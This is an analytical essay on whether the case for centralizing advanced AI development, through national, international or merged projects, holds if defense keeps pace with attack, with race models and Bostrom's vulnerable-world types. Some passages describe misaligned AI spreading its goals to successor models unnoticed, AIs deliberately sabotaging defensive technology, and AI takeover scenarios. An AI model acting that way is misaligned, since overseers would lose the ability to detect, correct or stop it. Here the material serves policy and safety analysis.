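# Arguments for centralizing AI control that survive a defense-favoring world

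## Proposals to centralize AI and the assumption that attack is easier than defense

Centralizing AI means moving the development of the most advanced AI systems, or the decisions about them, from several bodies to one. Today a few competing companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build those systems. Researchers, an advisory commission to the US Congress and, in one early promise, OpenAI have proposed moving some or all of this work to a single body before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is roughly AI that can do nearly all the economically useful work people do.

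A common argument for centralizing control of AI is that AI will make attack easier than defense, and that a weapon nobody can defend against should have very few owners. But defenders will have AI too, and they may keep pace with attackers. Other arguments for centralizing concern rivalry, caution, time and money, and may not depend on any claim about weapons. The question is which of these arguments still hold if defenders do keep pace.

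A frontier developer is an organization able to build models at or near the highest existing capability. Governments have sometimes identified such models by the computing power used to train them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required companies to report on any model they trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). His successor revoked the order.

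A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers can create one by accident because they train a system by rewarding its behavior and cannot specify its goals directly. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop such a system. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes several ways people could lose control of AI. Companies and armies might hand over so many decisions that they cannot take them back, or one person might release a capable agent without safeguards. AI systems might also take over AI research and improve their successors faster than anyone can supervise.

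### Forms of centralization

The most familiar proposal to centralize AI is a single national project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, as *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026) notes. The commission wants the US to reach AGI first. Hendrycks and his co-authors take the goal to be a strategic monopoly, a lead so large that rivals would have to accept American terms.

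Such a project might not require the government to buy any companies. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no side on whether centralizing is wise, points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and compel firms to accept defense contracts. If the government took most of the computing power, nobody else could train a frontier model, though lawyers dispute how far the Act extends. Others would nationalize the companies outright. Ackerman's October 2026 opinion piece, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction that should not stay with oligarchs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, published that June, argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management in the name of safety or security, which may be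 true but doesn't show whether the current calls are wrong.

An international project would put several governments in charge. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest version, in which one consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. The proposal's stated aim is to reduce existential risk, and the consortium would share the benefits among countries.

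Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is more detailed and less universal. It models the project on Intelsat, through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. The founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because of their place in the chip supply chain. The US would hold 52% of the votes, enough to settle routine matters alone, but deploying a model would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI.

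The reasons for giving this body a monopoly, at least temporarily, have little to do with weapons. A monopolist could slow down while AI was improving fastest, when even a pause of a few months might be valuable. It could put useful applications ahead of dangerous ones. It could also more easily protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, from being copied by thieves. Forethought's companion note, *AGI and World Government*, adds that if AI progress accelerates enough, the first project to reach AGI could become a de facto world government, in which case a coalition of democracies would be a better owner than a single state. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) presents a global project as a condition on which states could lift an earlier ban. Its main complaint is also that today's developers treat one another as competitors.

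National and international projects protect against different risks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) models its institutions on nuclear arms control. It ranks a national project as the most secure against theft, followed by an allied project and then a private company. It also warns that a national project would alarm other states and could help its owners undermine democracy at home.

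A single decision point is a milder form of centralization. Many developers may go on working, but one body must approve before anyone trains or releases a dangerous model. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the Intelsat proposal, includes such a rule in its draft treaty. Members would need the organization's approval to train a model using more than 10^27 floating-point operations, and would have to train it under oversight to verify that it would not gain the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. The draft combines this rule with a central project, but the rule doesn't require one, since a body that only grants permission can oversee one developer or twenty. In a footnote, the author reports growing more hesitant about the whole plan, partly from a rising expectation that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

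Developers could also centralize by merging their efforts. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions, so its 2018 Charter promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise seems to remain formally in force, since Not For Private Gain's *november update*, from a campaign group critical of the company, lists it as surviving OpenAI's restructuring along with the rest of the Charter. The company's emphasis has changed, though. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, does not repeat the promise and prefers a future in which people hold decentralized power over AI, but expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety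 problems before going further.

### The standard security argument

So far the balance between attack and defense has stayed mostly in the background. It comes to the front in the argument that most people have in mind when they compare AI to nuclear weapons, a relative of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a short essay that its author offers as a question more than an answer, contains nearly every step. Set out in order, the argument runs:

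Premise 1: Advanced AI makes it cheap to cause mass harm, for example with an engineered pathogen.

The second premise is that the cost of training a system with any given ability falls quickly, so many people will eventually have such systems unless somebody prevents it.

Premise 3: Among many holders, someone will sooner or later use a system for mass harm, or lose control of one that causes it.

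Premise 4: Defense cannot keep up. No defense that society can afford would hold the damage to a tolerable level.

The fifth premise is that if mass harm is coming and nobody can defend against it, the only remedy is to stop the capability from spreading, which requires an authority strong enough to stop everyone else from building it.

Conclusion: Access to the most advanced AI must stay in a few hands.

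The argument assumes offense dominance, the condition in which attack beats any affordable defense, in Premise 4. Premise 1 is weaker because it concerns only how cheap attack is, and offense dominance also depends on how well defense works. Arson, for example, has always been cheap, and a match costs far less than a fire brigade, yet fire codes and fire engines keep cities' losses bearable. Premise 5 is a conditional that applies only if nobody can defend, which is what Premise 4 asserts. Someone could therefore accept every other premise and still avoid the conclusion by denying Premise 4.

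The essay supports Premise 4 by arguing that as threats and attackers multiply, spending on defense must grow exponentially while spending on offense grows only linearly, since attackers can pick whichever target the defenders neglected. Releasing two pandemics at once costs less than preparing for several, and a society that solved the problem of pandemics might still fall to another threat. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on more concrete evidence. Cures take longer to develop than pathogens take to spread. Power and water systems run on software that their operators leave unpatched for years, sometimes decades, because the systems cannot be shut down or the software's maker has gone out of business. This is good evidence about pathogens and old infrastructure but not about attack in general, and Hendrycks and colleagues concede that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser,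 holds up better.

The premise also covers AI systems as attackers. The essay includes a misaligned superintelligence among the cheap and catastrophic technologies that defenders could not stop, and Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that after the release of one powerful system "there may be no wrestling back control". Both are claims that defense would lose, which is easy to miss because they appear in discussions of alignment rather than weapons.

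Even if Premise 4 holds, the argument supports keeping AI in a few hands, but not in a single project. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that attack is easier than defense but reject a monopoly. They would keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, and let the great powers deter one another by threatening to sabotage any bid for dominance. They argue that a giant American project would be visible by satellite and open to attack before it finished, and that China would not wait for the result. A reader replying beneath the essay argues the opposite, that because firearms gave peasants a threat knights had to respect, cheap weapons in many hands protect ordinary people from the powerful. This assumes that ordinary people could survive the threat they would pose to one another.

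The argument loses force gradually as Premise 4 weakens. For example, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) treats keeping bad actors from stealing model weights as more important the more AI leads to strongly offense-dominant technologies.

### What the balance measures

Military scholars usually express the offense-defense balance as a ratio of costs. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998) compares what an attacker must spend to take territory with what the defender has spent to hold it. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defenses, the balance is 3 to 1.

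A single number hides something. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, start from a function F(A, D), which gives the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. They then fix a level of success S* and define

R(D) = D / min{A : F(A, D) = S*}

that is, the defender's investment divided by the smallest attacking investment that achieves S*. A larger R means an easier attack; the $3 million example gives one third. Because R depends on D, the balance can shift when both sides merely spend more. A wall along half a border is nearly useless, since the attacker walks around it, while a wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much.

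In Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple models of ground invasion and of the hunt for undiscovered software flaws, extra spending on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. When both spend little, the attacker finds gaps the defender missed, and as spending grows the defender eventually covers nearly everything. This counts against the idea that defenders must always fall exponentially behind. But Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that the pattern holds for missile defense, one of the essay's own examples.

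In this report, the offense-defense balance for AI is how much defenders must spend, relative to attackers, to keep the damage from attacks tolerable. Let F(A, D) be the damage when attackers spend A and defenders spend D, and let T be the most damage society can tolerate. The balance is D/A, where D is the smallest amount that keeps F(A, D) at or below T. A defense-favoring world is one in which defenders with access to comparable AI can keep losses from attack tolerable at a cost they can bear.

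*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) suggests that the cyber balance could tip toward defense if defenders with privileged access to frontier models automate software patching and intrusion response. But privileged access means that someone is keeping the models from everyone else, so this kind of defense already depends on a little centralization.

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, finds that writers use "offense-defense balance" to refer to spending, the extent of damage, the power to coerce and mere inconvenience, and doubts that a single definition could cover them all. We need to keep three meanings separate when judging centralization.

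One is a favorable cost ratio: a dollar of defense offsets a dollar of attack, or more.

Another is tolerable losses in practice, which don't depend on the ratio alone. Suppose it takes five dollars of defense to offset each dollar of attack. If attackers can raise $10 million and defenders can comfortably spend $1 billion, society is fine despite the poor ratio. But even a good ratio doesn't protect a hospital that buys no defense. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this point about companies with weak security, arguing that an attacker who invests something has the advantage over a defender who invests nothing, whatever the technology.

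Finally, defense has to arrive in time. A vaccine may be cheap and highly effective but come a year after the pathogen. A software patch may exist, but the power station that needs it may be unable to shut down to install it. Averages over a decade hide these delays, and a single catastrophe during one of them could outweigh defense's average advantage.

What follows assumes that all three conditions hold: defense is cheap enough relative to attack, defenders pay for it and keep their losses tolerable, and the defenses are in place before the attacks come. The assumption covers attacks by both people and AI systems, so defenders can contain a misaligned AI that escapes, copies itself and tries to seize money or weapons. It does not cover harm that involves no attack, such as a slow handover of decisions that nobody can later reverse.

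These conditions are generous, and they do not describe the present. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research finding that offense is ahead in biosecurity and that AI may be widening the gap. Lohn reviews eighteen arguments about cyber conflict, nine for each side, and finds no single answer on which side AI will help. The conditions are still useful because an argument for centralizing that succeeds under them does not depend on offense dominance. It is much less clear whether the world could reach them without some centralization. If defenders had to coordinate to get there, defense might itself require some central authority, a possibility that needs separate examination after the arguments.

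## Which arguments fail when defense keeps pace

An argument for centralizing can depend on offense dominance without mentioning weapons. A test for this has four steps.

1. Write the argument out as premises and a conclusion.
2. Suppose a defense-favoring world.
3. Mark each premise as false, weaker or untouched. If the conclusion needs a premise that comes out false, the argument fails.
4. Go back over the untouched premises and look for places where the balance re-enters. "One careless developer could ruin everything" mentions no attack, but it may be true only if nobody could limit the damage.

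An argument that passes may still be a bad one, since the test looks for only one kind of mistake.

### Keeping dangerous capabilities from misusers

The security argument set out earlier depends on defense never being able to keep up. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner describes a common version that depends only on society not being ready yet. In this version, AI will make catastrophic attacks easier, some people will try them, and present defenses cannot reliably stop them, so the only way to manage the risk is to keep the models from spreading.

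The premise that terrorists will try to use AI still holds in a defense-favoring world. The premise that AI makes attacks easier is weaker, because attacks become easier to attempt but not easier to carry out successfully. The premise that society is not ready is false by assumption, and without it there is no catastrophic risk for restriction to manage.

Hendrycks and colleagues, whose nonproliferation plan Toner is criticizing, would probably accept this. In their decision chart for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, they would let technology that favors defense spread widely. They would clearly restrict only technology that favors offense and could do catastrophic harm. They disagree with supporters of open release largely about which kind of technology AI is.

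Toner herself rejects a different step of the argument. She accepts that society is not ready but does not think restriction is the remedy, because the cost of any given ability falls too quickly for restriction to last. She thinks a task that requires a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a gaming laptop only a couple of years later. A ban on models that can help a novice engineer smallpox would therefore have to cover smaller and smaller computers, and would become more invasive and less effective over time. Toner would rather use the time before a capability spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to secure infrastructure, stockpile protective equipment and develop broader vaccines.

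The buffer may be short. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimate in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that the best models are at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones. They also worry that a society relying on restriction alone would be badly exposed if someone found a much cheaper way to train models.

Centralization could make it easier to restrict access to AI, since one developer is surely easier to supervise than twenty. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, observe that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. This argument concerns how to restrict access, and strong defense removes most of the reason to do so.

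Timing can still affect the balance between offense and defense. Toner thinks that in some cases defenders could use the newest models against attackers who have only older ones. Like the privileged access discussed earlier, this head start depends on someone withholding models, but it doesn't require a single project. Several developers could each give defenders early access, or a common rule could require it. One impatient developer might spoil the arrangement by releasing a model early, so it matters who can release a model alone.

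### Protecting model weights from theft

A thief who copies a model's weights gets its abilities without paying to train it. This risk is a reason to have a single AI project only if thieves will try to steal weights, stolen weights would cause grave harm, and one project would lose its weights less often than several would.

Forethought's note on a single Western project examines the last of these. One project would have less "attack surface" (places where an attacker could get in) because it would run fewer security systems and perhaps fewer models. It would also have more money for security than any one of several projects, and probably the government's best protection. But it would be a more valuable target, so rivals would attack it harder, and perhaps earlier, before its defenses were ready. Every employee and building is also a possible way in, so a large enough project could be more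 exposed than several smaller ones combined.

Forethought leaves open whether centralizing would reduce theft overall. It thinks a merger is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to try and would then have more reason to. It also points out that a government could provide or require strong security at several companies.

Suppose, for illustration, that four projects each run an independent 5% chance of having their weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. A single project is safer if its own chance stays below 19%, and more dangerous if the extra attacks push it higher. If better cyber defense cuts the chance for each of the four to 0.5%, the chance of at least one theft drops to about 2%, so even a perfectly secure single project would reduce it by only about two percentage points.

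Strong defense weakens this argument both by preventing some thefts and by limiting what thieves can do with the weights. Theft can still do harm through rivalry rather than weapons. Forethought notes that theft shortens the leader's lead, and that a country with a shorter lead has more reason to race. This part of the argument therefore holds only if the argument about safety races does.

### Getting ahead before a rival wins

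The first-mover argument is usually about countries:

Premise 1: AI that speeds up AI research could carry one country far ahead of the rest.

Premise 2: A lead that large would bring a decisive strategic advantage, enough to override everyone else.

Premise 3: A hostile rival might get there first.

Premise 4: Pooling a country's chips and researchers in one project would improve its chances.

Conclusion: The country should centralize before its rival does.

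Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects more specific fears. AI might locate and destroy a rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or it might make an impenetrable missile shield possible. Either would leave the rival unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The paper also reports the political scientist James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could thwart such schemes and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect spies to make any lead short-lived.

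If defense keeps pace, Premise 2 is false because the leader cannot overrule everyone else, even if it grows much richer than they do. Premises 1 and 3 may still be true, but they are far less alarming because coming second is no longer a disaster. Premise 4 is doubtful either way. Forethought warns that China might respond by centralizing too, and that bureaucracy and weaker competition could slow the merged project down.

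The missile shield complicates this, because it is a defensive technology that would let its only owner attack without fear of retaliation. Everyone else needs good defenses of their own, and in a defense-favoring world defenders have access to comparable AI. This already assumes that no country gets so far ahead that the others' AI stops being comparable. The first-mover argument therefore fails partly because the assumption rules out the large lead on which the argument depends.

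People disagree about how large a lead defenders could tolerate. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected that *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a misaligned superintelligence takes over the world, underrates defense. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the scenario, replied that defenders six months behind would probably lose, but that he would be more optimistic if several companies were within three months of one another. Tom Davidson, a Forethought researcher, thought a six-month lag would be fine because the physical infrastructure needed for a takeover takes years to roll out. He added that if Buterin is right about defense, this is a reason to oppose a single project. That seems correct, provided at least one of the competitors has an AI it can trust.

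Forethought suggests ways to keep the gap small without a merger. A government could require the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best. It could also require the leader to sell other projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model.

Two parts of the first-mover argument survive. The first is that even unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis, as Rendall and his co-authors point out. This hardly favors a giant national project, which would give rivals more to worry about. The second is former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's idea that a country with a healthy lead can use some of it to make AI safe. Rendall and his co-authors object that he assumes China would not start a preventive war, and that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. But the value of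 the extra time doesn't depend on conquering anyone, so the idea belongs with the arguments for slowing down.

### Four kinds of vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom considers technological catastrophe more generally. His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in world GDP of more than 50% lasting over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question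 but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

Bostrom divides the possible vulnerabilities into four types.

In the **Type-1 ("easy nukes")** scenario, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Some people do, and cities are destroyed. This scenario requires offense dominance. Bostrom says the vulnerability ends once it becomes reasonably affordable to stop the explosions from causing unacceptable damage, which is nearly the definition of a defense-favoring world. Without such protection, he suggests, halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because for all we know a single person would be enough.

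In a **Type-2a ("safe first strike")** vulnerability, a few powerful actors have strong incentives to use destructive power. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which the side that struck first could destroy the other's missiles and submarines. Many strategists think the real Cold War became more stable once both sides had forces that would survive a first strike. Defense strong enough to protect those forces removes most of the reason to strike first, so this example also depends on offense dominance.

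But the category is wider than the example. In a note, Bostrom includes a race to superintelligence in which the leading developer must either launch an AI before it is safe or lose to someone more reckless. The developers in that race impose a risk on the rest of the world without attacking anyone, and strong defense does not obviously change their incentives.

In **Type-2b ("worse global warming")** cases, many people each do a little damage because they benefit from it, and the total is devastating. There is no attacker to repel, so the danger doesn't depend on offense dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues fear a similar process, in which firms gradually hand decisions to AI because those that refuse fall behind. This concern survives when defense keeps pace, but it is a poor argument for a single project. One developer could sell the same system to every firm, and each would face the same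 pressure to rely on it. Rules about how firms use AI would address the problem more directly.

In Bostrom's **Type-0 example, "surprising strangelets"**, a physics experiment unexpectedly converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Nobody intends harm, so strong defense against attackers would not help. A central authority might not help either, because Bostrom reserves this type for bad luck, where the people involved would have gone ahead even if they had coordinated well. He allows that caution by whoever could run the experiment first could help, as long as less cautious people don't follow. That gives some support to a body that can stop those people, but only if the body is itself cautious.

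Bostrom's general remedies are far more effective policing and stronger global governance. He notes that a dominant superpower could in theory provide the governance, but neither remedy requires one organization to do all the research.

### Accidents and loss of control inside a developer

In Bostrom's typology, an AI accident can be either bad luck or a coordination failure, rather than simply an attack. It is bad luck if well-coordinated developers would have made the same mistake, and a coordination failure if the developers went ahead because a rival was close behind.

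A misaligned AI inside a developer may already be past the defenses that an outside attacker would normally have to breach, because staff have given it access to their code and computers to do its work. Suppose a company uses such a system to help train its successor, the tests miss the problem, and the successor picks up some of the same unintended goals. Engineers then rely on the successor to check the next model. By this point people may have lost much of their control over the research, without a break-in or anything else that an outside defender could have detected. A Lawfare analysis of government licensing makes the related argument that reviews focused on deployment overlook serious risks from AI that companies use internally.

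The defenders' own tools may also be unreliable. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, the AI researcher Abram Demski objected that if all the best AIs were misaligned and working together, those same AIs would build the defensive technology and could do it badly on purpose. Davidson proposed that human experts independently list the most promising defenses and treat the AI with suspicion if it missed a good one. Kokotajlo doubted that a company's staff could tell sabotage from a reasonable difference in priorities, or agree on what to do about it.

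Having comparable AI helps defenders only if that AI is really on their side. Being able to contain a system after it escapes doesn't address what happens before the escape or guarantee that the developer will notice. Toner limits her case for adaptation in much the same way, writing that people have long experience of dangerous tools in bad hands but none with machines more capable than themselves.

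### Strong cyber defense, weak biological defense

In the cases so far, defense has kept pace either everywhere or nowhere. The case is harder if it keeps pace in cybersecurity but not in biology. Then software companies and hospitals fix flaws before attackers can use them, but vaccines still arrive too late.

There are reasons to expect defense to keep pace better against software attacks than against pathogens. Kapoor and Narayanan note in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, yet they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Pathogens are different because they copy themselves. Bostrom compares two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people a year. If they make one small, bulky nuclear bomb,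 civilization probably survives, though terrorism becomes a greater threat. If they make a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release, civilization probably doesn't last more than a few years.

Whether defense keeps pace has to be tested separately for hacking and pathogen design, because good firewalls don't protect anyone from disease. On that test, the misuse argument fails for hacking but not for pathogen design, where society is still not ready.

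A model that is good at network defense may also be good at virology, so a developer that publishes its weights to help defenders may also be giving everyone expert help with viruses. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but others can try to remove that training once they have the weights. Weak defenses against biological threats can therefore justify withholding a model that is harmless in every other respect.

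Strong cyber defense helps here because it lets developers protect such a model from theft, but it doesn't stop other people from training their own, which gets cheaper every year. This is a case for temporarily restricting the release of certain models, through a single decision point or a common rule, while biological defense catches up. The restriction would be easier to enforce with fewer developers, as Bernardi and colleagues' point about numbers implies, but it doesn't require a single developer.

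Governments could also put the controls on biology instead of AI. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored providers could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a synthesis machine. Kapoor and Narayanan would screen those orders and track dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI. If these measures are good enough, weak defenses in biology are a reason to centralize part of the biotechnology industry, but not AI development. If a capable model could show attackers how to evade the measures, there is still a case for restricting the model.

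### The arguments still to examine

The remaining arguments don't start from a claim about weapons, but each has a premise that might still depend on such a claim or that strong defense might change.

| Argument for centralizing | Premise to test |
|---|---|
| Competing developers cut safety to stay ahead | Losing to a rival is bad enough to justify the risk, even if the winner cannot override the loser |
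| More developers mean more chances of misaligned AI | One misaligned system is enough for catastrophe, even when others can defend against it |
| Any one developer can release a dangerous model alone | A mistaken release causes harm that nobody can limit afterwards |
| A single project could slow down at a dangerous point | Extra time prevents harms that strong defense would not |
| One project could pool computing power and talent | The pooled resources would make AI safer as well as more capable |

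## Why competing developers cut safety

The argument from rivalry involves no terrorists or hostile armies, only developers who would like to be careful but are afraid of coming second.

Premise 1: Safety work takes time, staff and computing power that a developer could otherwise use to finish sooner.

Premise 2: A developer loses enough when a rival finishes first that it will give up some safety for a better chance of winning.

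Premise 3: Its rivals reason the same way, so they all cut safety and nobody gains much ground.

Premise 4: A single project has no rival, and so has no reason to make this trade.

Conclusion: A single project would be safer than several competing ones.

The first three premises lead to a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts safety because its rivals might, and all end up worse off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a company that risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor if it delays a release for more testing. People who favor racing often think countries are in the same position. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes their view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. The paper disputes this view, partly because one side's racing makes the other more likely to race.

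### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the argument into a small mathematical model. In it, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

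µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 5, the gap in skill between the weakest and strongest possible teams is five times what a team can gain by dropping every precaution. If µ is 0.1, the gap is only a tenth of that gain, so cutting corners matters far more than skill.

In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward its rivals. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to companies and gives the example of e = 0.4, where a team considers a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster.

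Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in AI research when they wrote, because people knew what staff and money they had, but not how hard AI was or which route would get there. Since all the teams are in the same position, we can look for a safety level s such that, if every team chose it, none would want to change alone. To find s, let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount ε.

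1. The team's score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. This is the same however many rivals it has.
2. Winning is worth s to the team, because its AI works with probability s. Losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the expected gain from the cut is ε × se/µ.
3. The team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases its AI is now ε more likely to cause a disaster. The expected cost is ε/n.

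In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose total safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

Having more teams strengthens each team's incentive to cut safety. A team suffers the consequences of its own recklessness only if it wins, which seldom happens in a crowded race, while the benefit of a small cut in safety stays the same.

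With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose s = 1/5, which raises the chance of disaster to 80%. If e is 0.5 instead, the risk is zero with two teams but still 60% with five.

No team benefits from this. If the two teams with e = 1 were both completely safe, each would win half the time and have an expected payoff of 0.5. In equilibrium each still wins half the time, but half of those wins end in disaster, so the expected payoff is 0.25.

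Merging teams reduces risk in this model, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend it. They also suggest lowering enmity (e) by building trust, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims. Lowering enmity can substitute for merging. If five teams start with e = 0.5, merging them into two removes all the risk, but so does reducing e to 0.2 while all five keep competing.

The model gives much less support to Premise 4 than it seems. In the model, a team with no rivals would choose total safety, but only because competition is the only reason to cut corners that it includes. Real projects also have deadlines, budgets and impatient sponsors.

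### What the teams know about each other

Secrecy turns out to be safer than one might expect. Suppose each team learns its own capability, x, but not anyone else's. It then chooses

s = x/(en − e + 1)

again up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams can afford to be careful, while weak ones gamble because they have little chance otherwise.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, only the capability gap Δ between the top two teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ, while staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e. If the two teams are equally capable, Δ is zero and the leader takes no precautions.

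The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The reassuring zero for two moderately hostile teams disappears once they know anything about where they stand.

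More teams usually mean more danger, but adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. Only weak teams cut safety in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, for example, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Armstrong and colleagues think this justifies splitting teams up only in very specific situations.

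### How much a small lead decides

In the original model the team with the higher score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Research is rarely that predictable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states for a dangerous military technology. A state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

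where the lead is its score minus its rival's, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if m = 1, 73% if m = 10 and 99% if m = 50. As m grows without limit, the race becomes the one that Armstrong and his co-authors described.

More decisive races, in which luck matters less, are usually more dangerous. A state has little reason to cut corners if doing so barely improves its chances of winning, and as decisiveness (m) approaches zero, both states choose total safety. When a race is not very decisive, it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own, because a state that can see it is far behind may stop trying to catch up. In one worked case with high enmity, this shared knowledge becomes the more dangerous condition once m exceeds about 6.

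Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's precautions matter too, each state bears less of the harm from its own carelessness, so both are more careless. For two teams with µ = 1, e = 0.5, no information and no luck, which was the perfectly safe case above, their formula gives a 25% chance of disaster if winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety. Counting the loser's precautions seems closer to the AI industry, where the company in second place also runs powerful systems.

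The historical examples that Emery-Xu and colleagues give fit the model unevenly. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. As the estimates narrowed and a bomb looked feasible, the work became secret and hurried, as one would expect if the race had become more decisive. But they also mention, in a note, Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was apparent that Germany, its rival, would lose the war. This is awkward for Premise 4, since the project was itself centralized and national.

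### Racing toward an outcome the racers expect to be bad

In the models so far, developers compete once, and safety puts them at a disadvantage. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety delays AGI but lowers the chance of "doom" (a catastrophe that hits everyone).

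They find that splitting a fixed amount of resources among more firms shifts more of those resources toward speed. AGI arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in doom. Because the industry's total resources stay the same, the harm from competition here doesn't come from extra money flowing into the industry.

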